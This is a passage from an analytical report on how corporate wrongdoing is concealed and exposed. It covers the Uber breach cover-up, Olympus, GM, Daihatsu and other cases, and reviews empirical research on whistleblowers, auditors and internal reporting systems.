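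Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's first chief security officer in April 2015. He testified to the FTC on 4 November 2016. Ten days later a stranger emailed him, claiming to have copied Uber's database. Within about a day Sullivan's team knew that hackers had used stolen credentials to get into Uber's private code, found another access key there and taken about 600,000 licence numbers. The hackers had also taken records on some 57 million users. Uber admitted these facts in its July 2022 *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

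Sullivan arranged to treat the theft as research. Many companies run "bug bounty" programmes, which reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws. Uber nominally limited its rewards to $10,000 and told participants not to copy user data. But it paid these hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements stating that they had taken no data, which everyone involved knew was false.

The best description of how the secret worked inside the company comes from an FBI agent's affidavit, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Summons in a Criminal Case* (2020). The affidavit is an allegation, but it quotes Uber's own records, and a jury later convicted Sullivan. The response team kept a shared log, which included the line "This investigation does not exist." One entry required tight control over any discussion with other engineers. But Uber needed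 those engineers to replace access keys all over the company, and they would want to know why. According to the log, they were to be told that Uber was cleaning up after the breach of 2014. They could then replace the keys without learning of the new breach.

The members of the response team were misinformed about who else knew. According to the log, Sullivan was in direct contact with the "A-Team", the executives who reported to the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, but the agent concluded that only Sullivan and Kalanick knew the details. *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's appeals ruling in the case, adds that Sullivan did not inform Uber's general counsel but told other employees that he had. An uneasy member of the team could therefore believe that the company's leaders and lawyers were handling the matter. Misleading staff in this way is an easy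 way to prevent objections, particularly from conscientious people.

Before the agreements went out, one employee told Sullivan that they falsely said the hackers had taken no data. Sullivan replied that the wording would stay. The employee later refused to speak to investigators until prosecutors promised not to use his statements against him. He had a reason to keep quiet, because he had questioned the wording and then helped carry out the plan.

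The in-house and outside lawyers who dealt with the FTC did not know about the breach. In December 2016 one of them sent Sullivan a draft answer stating that Uber had encrypted all new database backups since August 2014. The hackers had just stolen an unencrypted backup made after that date. Sullivan replied that Uber could present "a pretty compelling narrative", and the false answer went to the FTC. In April 2017 he approved a letter asking the agency to close its investigation. The FTC refused, but that August it announced a proposed settlement that did not mention the new breach. Its staff had been questioning people who believed their own answers, so even a skilled interviewer would have detected nothing.

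The hackers were outsiders, so people outside Uber had known about the breach from the first day. Uber paid them before it had identified them, and did not know that they had an accomplice with his own copy of the data. The secret therefore depended on three criminals staying quiet. One of them, Brandon Glover, told investigators he was surprised that Uber had paid in full, and that he understood why only when he later heard of the 2014 breach.

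A change of chief executive ended the concealment. Kalanick stepped down in June 2017 and Dara Khosrowshahi replaced him in August. In September, Khosrowshahi was due a briefing on the incident, and Sullivan asked his team for a summary. Their summary was accurate and said that the hackers had reached potentially all rider and driver data and still held it when they made contact. Sullivan cut both points before he sent it on, and claimed that Uber had paid only after identifying the hackers. Khosrowshahi could have learned the truth then by asking the team that wrote the summary. Sullivan also lied to outside lawyers who were investigating the incident for Uber, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The lawyers and the new management found out anyway. On 21 November 2017, one year and one week after the first email, Khosrowshahi fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

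A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and the judge gave him three years' probation. On appeal, he pointed out that he had told Kalanick. The Ninth Circuit dismissed this in a footnote, so a subordinate who informs only his chief executive cannot count on that as a defence. The judges also held that it did not matter whether Sullivan had a personal duty to inform the FTC, because Uber had one and the jury must have found that he caused Uber to breach it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) of 29 June shows that the justices declined to hear his case. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick.

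### Olympus: losses that one president left to the next

The Japanese camera and endoscope maker Olympus lost heavily on financial investments around 1990 and did not report the losses. Japan's accounting rules at first let companies record such investments at their purchase price. When stricter rules were about to take effect in the late 1990s, Olympus moved the losses to funds outside its books, a practice known in Japan as *tobashi*.

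Suppose a company has paid 100 for assets now worth 30. It deposits money at a bank, the bank lends 100 to a friendly fund against that deposit, and the fund buys the assets at the old price. The company's accounts then show no loss, because the fund now holds the loss of 70. GlobalCapital's *Olympus fraud reflects poorly on Japan’s governance* reports that Olympus used three European banks for this.

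The fund must repay its loan one day, so the company has to find a way to give it 70 without saying why. It might buy a business worth 10 from the fund for 80. Olympus did this with three small companies, whose value it wrote down soon after buying them. It also paid advisers $687 million in connection with its purchase of Gyrus, a British maker of medical equipment, for about $2 billion in 2008. Normal fees for such a deal are one or two per cent of the price. The original losses were invisible by then, but the payments that covered them were recent and absurdly large, and outsiders could see some of them in the accounts.

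Very few people at Olympus understood the whole arrangement at any one time. A news report republished by Equipo Nizkor, citing a single unnamed source, names Hisashi Mori, an executive vice-president, and Hideo Yamada, an internal auditor, as the leaders of the cover-up. They informed the president, Tsuyoshi Kikukawa, whose predecessor had also known. The hidden losses peaked at ¥130 billion. If the report is right about Yamada, someone whose job was to find such schemes was helping to lead this one, and it would have been risky for employees to report their suspicions to him.

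Olympus also needed outside help. *3 guided Olympus' loss-hiding* (2011) reports that three former employees of securities firms exchanged more than 2,000 emails with Olympus executives about the scheme and received over ¥1.1 billion. Like IAV at Volkswagen, they kept the secret of a company that paid them.

Olympus's auditors discovered one of the transfers in 1999 and confronted the company, which first denied it and then admitted a loss of about ¥17 billion. The rest stayed hidden for another twelve years. The executives' partial admission seemed to explain what the auditors had found. Audi later used the same method when it admitted to one of its three undisclosed devices.

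In July 2011 the small Japanese business magazine *FACTA*, which had a source inside Olympus, questioned the price of the three companies. Michael Woodford, a British manager who had become president that April, had a friend translate the article and then questioned his colleagues in a series of letters. He hired accountants to examine the Gyrus payments, and in October he called on Kikukawa and Mori to resign. On 14 October the board instead removed Woodford, two weeks after making him chief executive. He gave his documents to the *Financial Times*. Olympus defended the payments for three more weeks, then admitted on 8 November that it had used them to cover old losses.

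The concealment lasted about thirteen years, counting from the transfers of the late 1990s. Olympus appointed a committee of lawyers and an accountant, led by a former Supreme Court judge. In its 185-page report, the committee called the management "rotten to the core" and described a secret operation by some executives, led by top management, according to the Foreign Policy Association. The Jamaica Observer (2011) reported that the committee credited Woodford with exposing the deception. Kikukawa, Mori and Yamada pleaded guilty the next year.

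Unlike other insiders, Woodford had no part in the old losses to protect, because he had spent his career in the European business, and he could demand documents as president. These advantages were not enough in the boardroom, where every other director voted against him. Most of them did so because they had learned to side with Kikukawa, and they probably did not know about the losses.

### General Motors: a defect that many people partly understood

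The GM engineer who disguised the change to the ignition switch confused investigators after 2006, but his actions alone cannot explain why such a large company took until 2014 to recall the cars.

The way GM made decisions explains much of this. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes a committee called VAPIR that reviewed changes to cars in production. GM staffed it with engineers from different vehicle systems so that someone would notice if a fault in one system affected another. VAPIR was meant to catch problems like the link between a slipped switch and a disabled airbag, but it missed this one. The switch went through an "astonishing number of committees" (quoted from the report by NAFUSA), but the investigators could not work out who had made a decision. When nobody makes a decision, a defect can go unfixed without anyone having to hide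 it.

The Insurance Journal (2014) reported that the product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park. Some employees told the investigators they took no notes at safety meetings because they thought GM's lawyers did not want any. Top officials, including the chief executive, Mary Barra, knew few details, and the board first heard about the switch in February 2014. No source gives the number of people who understood the whole defect. Dozens knew that the engines stalled, a smaller group tracked the failed airbags, and by 2012 some supervisors and lawyers had connected the two.

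Mark Hood, an engineer working for a crash victim's family, solved the puzzle. Brooke Melton had died in Georgia in 2010 when her Cobalt crashed. Her parents' lawyer, Lance Cooper, hired Hood, who bought a new replacement switch and compared it with the one from her car. The parts had the same number but different springs and plungers. In April 2013 Cooper questioned GM's switch engineer under oath about the difference, and ten months later GM began the recall. Hood needed no secret documents. GM's own investigators could have made the same comparison at any time since 2006, but they trusted the part number, which Cooper had no reason to do.

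Regulators had information too. The Center for Auto Safety complains in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that Valukas ignored 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled cars, which GM had reported to NHTSA by the end of 2013. A claim does not prove that the switch caused a crash, and cars of any model produce some claims. Still, NHTSA had a large body of evidence, and nobody there connected it with the switch. The group also objects that Valukas interviewed no one about a 2001 decision to use the shorter, weaker plunger. If the case began with that decision, it spans thirteen years rather than the twelve usually given.

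### Daihatsu: falsified tests since 1989

Daihatsu, a small-car maker owned by Toyota, falsified safety tests for longer than any other company discussed here kept its secret. In April 2023, after an employee reported the practice, it admitted rigging side-collision tests. It had altered the door lining of the test cars, so they differed from the cars it sold. CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* puts the number of affected cars at 88,000, made in Thailand and Malaysia. Daihatsu admitted a second problem with side-collision tests in May and commissioned an independent committee.

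In December the committee reported irregularities in another 174 items, which spanned 25 categories of test and affected 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). One employee's report about a door lining had led, within eight months, to findings that covered most of Daihatsu's range. Daihatsu had built some of these cars for Toyota, Mazda and Subaru. It suspended shipments of all the models it was then producing. Fortune (2023) reported that the oldest case dated from 1989 and that the number of cases rose from 2014.

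The committee's chairman, Makoto Kaiami, compared the working conditions to a black box. He said people on the manufacturing sites were under so much pressure to deliver good results that they could not report problems up the chain of command, and he blamed senior managers for being so remote from them. In this account, the staff hid the falsification from superiors who had made honesty impractical by setting schedules that left no time to fail a test. Volkswagen's engineers told their managers, who ordered them to continue, while Daihatsu's staff seem to have assumed they would get the same answer.

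There is no count of the people who took part. The total must be large, because staff came and went over 34 years, but each person may have known only about the tests in their own section. Quite possibly, nobody at Daihatsu knew about all 174 items until the committee listed them. Daihatsu's directors, its parent company, the regulators and the carmakers that sold its cars under their own names all relied on the test reports.

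Outsiders had little chance of noticing. Anyone can measure a diesel car's exhaust on the road, but checking a crash test means destroying a car, and a car that passes may still have been certified with false paperwork. Toyota said it knew of no accidents connected with the irregularities. This helps to explain why they went undetected for 34 years, because no victims' families hired lawyers and no engineer like Hood took the doors apart. However, the 34 years are counted from an isolated case in 1989, which does not prove that the practice continued without a break. Counting from the increase in 2014 gives nine years.

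### The eight companies compared

The table lists the companies roughly by how many people understood the hidden fact, fewest first. The order is a judgement, because FTX is the only case with anything close to a count.

| Company | Who understood it | Start | First internal objection | First outside warning | Exposure | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | Four executives | July 2019 | Spring 2022 (press report) | November 2022 | November 2022 | 3 years 3 months | Customers withdrew their money |
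| Olympus | A few executives at a time, three advisers | Late 1990s | Mid-2011 | 1999 (auditors) | November 2011 | About 13 years | A magazine and a new chief executive |
| Uber | Chief executive, security chief, response team | November 2016 | Late 2016 | November 2016 (the hackers) | November 2017 | 1 year | A new chief executive and outside lawyers |
| Enron (Chewco) | Some finance staff and lawyers | November 1997 | Late 1997 | September 2000 | November 2001 | 4 years | Falling prices, then press reports |
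| Theranos | Two leaders fully, laboratory staff in part | 2010 | 2007 (Carreyrou's account) | 2008–09 (drug companies) | October 2015 | 5 to 6 years | Former staff and a reporter |
| Volkswagen | Dozens of engineers and managers, a supplier | May 2006 | May 2006 | March 2014 | September 2015 | 9 years 4 months | Road tests and regulators |
| General Motors | Dozens in part, few fully | 2002 | By 2004 (the stalls) | 2007 (the airbags) | February 2014 | 12 years | An engineer working for a plaintiff |
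| Daihatsu | Many staff, each perhaps in part | 1989 | By April 2023 | None known | April 2023 | Up to 34 years | An employee's report |

At FTX, Enron, Theranos, Volkswagen and Daihatsu, someone inside objected before any outsider is known to have had evidence. But Daihatsu is the only one of the eight cases where an employee's report led directly to an admission. In the others, the concealment ended when someone outside the group responsible made a demand that the group could neither refuse nor satisfy with a false explanation. FTX's customers wanted cash, American regulators withheld a certificate from Volkswagen, and Cooper questioned GM's engineer under oath. Khosrowshahi and Woodford count as outsiders despite their rank because both had arrived too late to share the blame.

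Apart from those at Olympus and Uber, the secrets known to more people lasted longer, and the two most widely known among staff, at GM and Daihatsu, are among the three that lasted longest. This is surprising, because each additional person could leak the secret. But it does not mean that a conspirator should recruit more people.

One reason is that the number of insiders grows over time. Imagine a test department of 20 people that replaces two of them every year and teaches each newcomer to falsify results. After 34 years, 88 people have known the secret, though never more than 20 worked there at once. The secret's long duration explains the large number of insiders, rather than the reverse. Volkswagen's circle of insiders grew in much the same way, with each new engine and each repair.

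The rows also count different things. The four executives at FTX shared one secret, whereas Daihatsu may have had 174 small ones, each known to a few people. GM's twelve years include a long period in which hardly anyone understood what was wrong. If GM is counted only from the spring of 2012 and Daihatsu from 2014, GM's duration falls to under two years and Daihatsu's to nine, and most of the pattern disappears. The pattern is weak evidence because it depends so heavily on the choice of starting dates.

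The eight cases are famous and well documented, and five are included because they differ in how widely knowledge had spread, so they are not a representative sample. All eight were eventually exposed. The table therefore cannot include a secret that two or three executives kept until they died, which would be the best evidence that small groups keep secrets longer. The small groups in the table may be the unlucky ones. FTX needed prices to keep rising, and Sullivan needed his chief executive to stay in the job. Olympus had neither problem for most of the thirteen years it hid its losses, and it shows that a handful of executives can keep a secret through several changes of auditor and at least one change of president. Eight exposed cases cannot show whether that is typical of small groups or exceptional.

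## Who exposes corporate wrongdoing, and why others stay silent

Eight famous cases are too few to show who usually exposes corporate wrongdoing, but researchers have studied samples of hundreds or thousands of frauds. Like the eight cases, these samples include only frauds that were discovered, but they are large enough to show whether Volkswagen's road testers or Theranos's former staff were typical. Some researchers also traced what happened to the employees who spoke up.

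### A count of 216 alleged frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. It concluded that employees, journalists and industry regulators detected many of the frauds, and that investors, auditors and the SEC together did not account for most of the detection.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales built their sample from class actions, which lawyers bring on behalf of all the shareholders who lost money. American law firms sue almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price, so the sample is unlikely to miss a fraud that became public and moved the price. Many such suits are baseless, so they cut 2,171 suits down to 216, as they explain in a full text finished shortly before publication (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009). They kept only suits against American companies with at least $750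 million in assets, which left 501. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and some special types, such as disputes over how banks had allocated shares in new listings. Finally, they removed 14 cases in which a company had apparently just made an optimistic forecast that turned out wrong.

All of these companies settled before a verdict, and almost none admitted wrongdoing. The 216 cases are therefore alleged frauds, and some may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

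To find out who exposed each fraud, the economists read about 800 news articles per case and looked for whoever first set events in motion. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited Jonathan Weil's article in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins. A year after first classifying the cases, they classified them all again without looking at their earlier answers. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they chose, which suggests that they usually identified the right moment.

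In 64 of the 216 cases, or 30%, the company's own managers or directors disclosed the problem. Most of these disclosures came with a change of management or a financial crisis. This fits Uber and Olympus, where a newly appointed chief executive uncovered what his predecessors had hidden. The economists set those 64 cases aside and asked who exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | 2007 draft | October 2009 text | October 2009 text, weighted by settlements and fines |
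|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | not given in the abstract | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | not given in the abstract | 14% | 16% |
| Media | 14% | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 16% | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 14% | 11% | 7% |
| SEC | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders, law firms | not given in the abstract | 11% | 8% |

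Employees rank first, but they exposed only 26 frauds, or 12% of the full set of 216, which includes frauds that companies disclosed themselves. The media's share nearly doubles when larger frauds are given more weight, because a reporter gains little from exposing a minor irregularity at an obscure company. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* accounted for ten of the eleven frauds that daily newspapers uncovered.

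Banks exposed none of the 152 cases, although they can know a great deal about a client. Barclays, for example, knew its loans funded most of the supposed outside equity in Enron's Chewco partnership, but it had no duty to tell Enron's shareholders.

The figure for short sellers assumes that unusually heavy short selling before a case was exposed means short sellers discovered it. Short sellers profit from spreading bad news about a company but do not want to be known as its source, so the economists checked how many shares investors had sold short in the three months before exposure. If the number was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year, they credited short sellers with the discovery. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22, and ten of the added cases had previously counted as disclosures by the company. But investors may also sell short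 because they have heard that bad news is coming, without having discovered anything. Without the adjustment, short sellers account for less than 4% of the cases that outsiders or employees exposed.

In the earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), employees and industry regulators had slightly larger shares, and auditors had the same share as the media. Employees led in both versions, so the main finding did not change. Some shares moved by three or four percentage points, which is a reasonable measure of how much the results depend on judging who exposed the wrongdoing first.

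The economists may also have credited reporters with some cases that employees exposed. They attributed a case to the media only if the article cited no source, but they could not rule out a secret tip from an insider. Theranos would be hard to classify under this rule because both outside sceptics and former employees helped the reporter.

Neither Theranos nor FTX could have been in this sample, because neither had shares on a stock exchange. Without a public share price, a company has no short sellers betting against it and few analysts studying it. Its investors may also lose everything without this leading to the kind of lawsuit the economists drew their cases from. Short sellers and analysts made nearly three in ten of the exposures that the economists credited to outsiders or employees, so a private company escapes a good part of this scrutiny.

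### Thefts that employers discovered

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes a much larger survey every two years. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), it asked investigators between July and September 2025 to describe the largest fraud they had worked on since the start of 2024, and received 2,402 usable answers from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. These figures suggest that employees' tips uncovered about 24% of all the frauds (55% of 43%), twice their share of the 216 large American cases. The median fraud lasted 12 months.

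These numbers are a poor guide to secrets kept by a company's leaders, because the survey covers only fraud by people against their own employer. In 90% of the cases, someone stole or misused the employer's property, for example by submitting false invoices. A colleague who notices such a theft can usually report it to a manager who wants it to stop, but when Volkswagen's engineers reported the emissions software, the managers they told wanted it to continue. The Volkswagen case falls outside the survey anyway, since the engineers were cheating regulators and customers for the company's benefit.

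A few of the results are more relevant to concealment by senior people. False financial statements occurred in only 6% of cases, but these frauds lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Senior people can override the controls that catch others, and subordinates have more to fear if they accuse them. Owners and executives also received no internal punishment in 12% of their cases, compared with 2% for managers and for other employees.

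Even when an employer discovers a theft, the public often does not learn of it. Someone informed the board of directors in 25% of the cases and the media in 1%. Many of these thefts were perhaps too small to concern a board. But organisations referred only 54% of the cases to law enforcement, the lowest share on record and down from 69% in the 2008 edition. Among those that did not refer a case, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Counting public scandals would therefore miss a large part of the wrongdoing that employers already know about.

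The sample is not random, because each investigator picked only their largest case and had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The sample could not include frauds that management suspected but decided not to investigate.

### What employees lose by speaking

Dyck and colleagues found 27 cases in which employees exposed a fraud. In ten, the employee's name never became public. The paper's introduction gives a higher share of hidden names, but its own list supports ten. In 14 of the 17 cases where the name did become public, the whistleblower reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or losing much of their responsibility.

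Some also had trouble starting again elsewhere. Jim Alderson, who exposed billing fraud at the hospital company Quorum, moved through five towns in ten years. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, received threats, had his home broken into and left his hometown. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, became alienated from his colleagues and later said he would not blow the whistle again.

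Most of this evidence comes from the whistleblowers themselves, and the order of events isn't always clear. Of the cases with a known whistleblower, 29% involved a suit for wrongful dismissal. Some of these people may have been fired for complaining internally, while others may have gone public in revenge for being fired. But the economists think the costs they observed understate what the average employee would face, because the people who expected to suffer most probably kept quiet.

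Congress tried to protect employees who exposed fraud in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, passed after the collapse of Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The act barred listed companies from firing employees for reporting fraud and required a confidential way to complain about accounting. Employees exposed 21 of the 114 frauds that ended before the act and 5 of the 38 that ended after it. At the earlier rate they would have exposed seven of those 38. A difference of two cases is too small to prove anything, but it gives no sign that the protection worked. The act could protect an employee's current job, but it could not make other companies willing to hire them, and job protection helps little if the fraud bankrupts the employer.

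### What rewards change

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit.

Whether speaking out makes financial sense depends partly on the size of the reward. Suppose it would cost an accountant $2 million in future earnings. If the government could recover $50 million, the minimum reward would be $7.5 million, so speaking out would pay on average if the chance of success were above about 27%. If the government could recover only $10 million, the minimum reward would be $1.5 million, and the accountant could lose money even if success were certain. With no reward, the accountant would lose the $2 million however strong the evidence was.

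The three economists tested the effect of rewards by comparing industries. Healthcare employees are more likely to qualify for a reward because the government pays many of the bills in their industry. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 frauds in healthcare (41%) and 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). The difference remained after the economists allowed for regulation and the number of management layers typical of each industry.

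This is suggestive, but it depends on seven cases. Donald McLendon, an executive, was the whistleblower in two of them and is listed with a $35 million reward for each. At HealthSouth, Weston Smith, a vice-president, appears to have spoken up to limit his own legal liability, and he was not suing for a reward. He still received a 27-month sentence. Healthcare employees may also differ from others in ways that the economists could not measure.

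Beatty's experience at Dynegy gives some idea of what happens when there is no reward. He considered betting against the company's shares but realised that this would break insider-trading rules. He gave information to a short seller, who did not pay him, and offered it to a newspaper, which refused to pay. The government would not hire him as a consultant. He got only a small consulting contract from a lawyer representing shareholders.

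People who oppose rewards worry that they attract false accusations. Dyck and colleagues looked for this in shareholder lawsuits. They found that 43% of healthcare suits (13 of 30) failed their tests for a serious case, compared with 58% of suits elsewhere (272 of 471). In their summary of the article, they argued that rewards should extend to corporate fraud in general. However, their test was indirect, since it counted shareholder suits, not employees' accusations.

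Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) examined lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act. Only 30% ended in a settlement, which raised the concern that rewards attract many claims without merit. However, a true accusation can also fail to settle if there is too little evidence to prove it, so the share of false accusations must be lower than 70%.

They also found that only half of the whistleblowers had complained inside the company before going to the authorities. Whistleblowers at badly governed companies were less likely to complain internally, with good reason, because those companies were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Requiring everyone to report internally first would therefore do the most harm to whistleblowers at the worst-governed companies.

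Few employers offer whistleblowers rewards of their own. ACFE's 2026 survey covered only organisations that had suffered a fraud, so its figures may not be typical of employers in general. In the Asia-Pacific region, 78% of these organisations had a hotline when the fraud occurred, but only 8% offered rewards. In the Middle East and North Africa, 70% had a hotline and 18% offered rewards.

The False Claims Act also offers no reward for exposing many of the secrets described earlier. Joseph Sullivan's concealment of the breach at Uber did not take money from the government, so an employee who reported it could not have claimed a reward under the Act.

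### Two million reports to management

Most complaints never leave the company. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of internal reporting systems, which let staff raise concerns with management, often anonymously.

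About 55% of the reports were about personnel issues such as harassment or discrimination. Another 16% were about business integrity, including bribery, conflicts of interest and falsified records, and 8% were about safety at work. Only 0.7% were about accounting, the subject the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had required such systems to cover. That is still about 14,000 reports, but whoever runs a hotline would have to recognise them among many complaints about managers and colleagues.

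A company with many reports may have more wrongdoing, or its staff may trust the reporting system enough to use it. To find out which, Stubben and Welch compared each company's use of its system with its later lawsuits, settlements and government fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of their study, which covered more than 900 systems. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and a 20.4% lower amount paid in settlements. The published article found a similar pattern for government fines.

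Stubben and Welch favour the explanation that reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. This is plausible for a dispute about harassment or a dangerous machine. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and break the law less often, in which case the reports themselves may prevent little. Stubben and Welch couldn't read the text of the reports, so they couldn't check whether a particular warning prevented a particular lawsuit.

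Companies that hardly used their reporting systems tended to have weaker governance and accounts that left more room for manipulating profits. This result matters more for secrets kept by leaders, because it means that the companies where reports are most needed produced fewer of them. Staff at these companies may distrust the hotline, or managers may not promote it.

An internal system is also limited when managers are responsible for the wrongdoing. Tyler Shultz took his doubts about the Edison to Elizabeth Holmes, and more than a year later she was threatening him with a lawsuit. Reporting a problem to managers can get it fixed if they did not know about it, but if they are hiding it, the report can warn them that an employee has noticed.

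### Testing whether anyone answers

A company may have a hotline that doesn't work in practice. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested this by sending four enquiries to each of nearly 250 companies. Each enquiry described possible misconduct (manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment or discrimination) and asked what to do about it. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) reported the first results, and the study later appeared in a journal as *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020).

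One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a dead telephone line, an email address that bounced, or a link to the wrong website. A frightened employee might not try again. When an enquiry did get through, more than 90% of the companies answered promptly, so the common claim that hotlines exist only for show is exaggerated.

When Soltes asked about a possible bribe, companies that he expected to have weak internal controls were more likely to tell him to go ahead without asking for details. They were also more likely to discourage anonymous reports, as were companies that regulators had recently punished. Overall, 13% of companies explicitly encouraged people to give their names.

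Soltes measured whether companies answered, which is much easier than investigating. He quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody investigated them adequately. When the company looked into one theft, it found more than seven calls about it going back two years. By then the scheme had cost more than $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

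The enquiries also concerned misconduct that a company's leaders would presumably want to stop, so Soltes could not test what happens when an employee describes something the chief executive ordered. At Wells Fargo, the hotline worked and officers received many reports about staff opening accounts that customers had not asked for, but the officers took no action.

### Why many can know and few report

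Dyck and colleagues point out that few frauds are possible without several employees knowing about them, and often helping. Yet of the 152 frauds the researchers examined, employees were the first to expose only 26. In most of the other 126, somebody inside probably knew but did not speak up before an outsider exposed the fraud. The researchers did not try to count the people who knew and said nothing, so we cannot use their figures to estimate how likely any one insider is to speak.

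The people who know the most about a fraud usually have the least to gain from exposing it, and few people have both the information and the incentive. An employee may learn of a fraud through ordinary work, while a short seller has to work through financial reports and a journalist has to find sources. But the employee risks a career by exposing it, while short sellers and journalists may profit. Of 17 journalists who exposed frauds, 18% had been promoted a year later and none had been demoted. Among their peers in similar jobs at the same publications, 10% had been promoted and 12% demoted. In the economists' statistical comparison, a financial incentive raised a group's chance of exposing a given fraud by 23 percentage points, and a lack of inside information lowered it by 15 points.

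Most employees who do object go first to someone they know. Among whistleblowers in ACFE's 2026 survey who told a person instead of using a formal channel, the largest group, 32%, told their direct supervisor. This makes sense when a colleague is stealing, but when the supervisor is responsible for the practice, as at Volkswagen, the complaint goes to the person with the most reason to bury it.

Employees who have reported a problem to their superiors may also feel that the decision now belongs to someone else, as some of Sullivan's staff at Uber may have. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed fewer frauds in industries whose companies had more layers of management. This may simply be because more layers put ordinary staff further from executives' decisions, but each layer also adds a manager who can fail to pass a complaint on.

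The insiders who understand a secret best have often taken part in it. In about a third of the cases with a known employee whistleblower, avoiding legal liability seems to have been a motive. But fear of liability can also keep people silent for years. Someone who has helped falsify a test has good reason to hide it while discovery seems unlikely, but once investigators are close, it becomes safer to confess before anyone else does. This would explain why complicit insiders tend to talk late. At Volkswagen, for example, an employee told Californian officials about the software after regulators had already rejected the company's excuses.

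Other people know too little to accuse anyone. Theranos's controller knew the company had no revenue, but not necessarily what Holmes was telling investors. An employee in that position who speaks up risks their career over something that may have an innocent explanation. Loyalty also keeps people quiet. IZA World of Labor, a series of research summaries for policymakers, lists moral reluctance alongside fear of retaliation among the reasons employees don't report wrongdoing. Many people think it is wrong to report a colleague even when they disapprove of what the colleague did.

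Better protection against dismissal would remove only some of the reasons employees stay silent. A protected employee may still lack proof, feel disloyal, or face prosecution for helping with the wrongdoing. Immunity or a reward gives someone who already has strong evidence more reason to report it, but neither helps an employee who sees only one part of a project recognise what the project is.

### Why the counts and the cases disagree about auditors and regulators

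External auditors ended none of the eight concealments described earlier, even though they had grounds for suspicion at Olympus and Enron. Yet auditors exposed 16 of the 152 frauds that Dyck and colleagues examined.

The difference is partly due to what companies were hiding. An ordinary audit would not have found Volkswagen's software or Daihatsu's altered door linings, because neither was visible in the accounts. The economists' sample contains many more accounting frauds. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, auditors exposed only frauds that forced a company to correct its published figures. External auditors uncovered no more than a few per cent of the cases in ACFE's survey, perhaps because a typical theft is too small to affect a large company's accounts.

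Auditors also had little incentive to speak up. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client around the same time, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way, and 5% of auditors of large companies in general. The company usually ended the relationship. Auditors who spoke up did not gain significantly more new clients to make up for the loss.

Auditors' record improved sharply after 2002. They exposed 7 of the 114 frauds that ended before the act, or 6%, and 9 of the 38 that ended later, or 24%. This increase is probably not due to chance, whereas the change for employees could be. Congress had banned audit firms from selling much of their consulting work to the companies they audited, and had given the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. Andersen's collapse had also shown every other firm that staying silent could ruin it.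 These changes all came within about a year, so nobody can say which mattered most. Auditors' behaviour evidently depends on who hires them and what they stand to lose, so their record before 2002 is a poor guide to how they behave now.

The disagreement over regulators has a different cause. Their importance varied enormously from case to case. They look minor in the overall figures, where industry regulators and other agencies exposed 13% of the frauds and the SEC 7%. But California's regulator and the EPA were decisive at Volkswagen, while the road safety agency never connected its evidence on General Motors to the switch.

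Dyck and colleagues credit whoever started the events that exposed a fraud. By that rule, the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars on the road would get all the credit, although the company confessed only under pressure from regulators. The study's count is therefore a good guide to who first notices fraud, but it undervalues people who can compel answers afterwards. The FTC could also compel answers from Uber, but it failed to expose the company's wrongdoing because nobody had yet given it a reason to doubt those answers.

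## How long concealment lasts: estimates of undetected cases and models of secrecy

Counts of who exposed corporate fraud leave out the frauds that nobody exposed, and these missing cases also distort estimates of how long secrets last. Economists who study price-fixing have worked out when the distortion matters, and others have used the collapse of Enron's auditor to estimate how much fraud stays hidden.

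### Why exposed cases give the wrong duration

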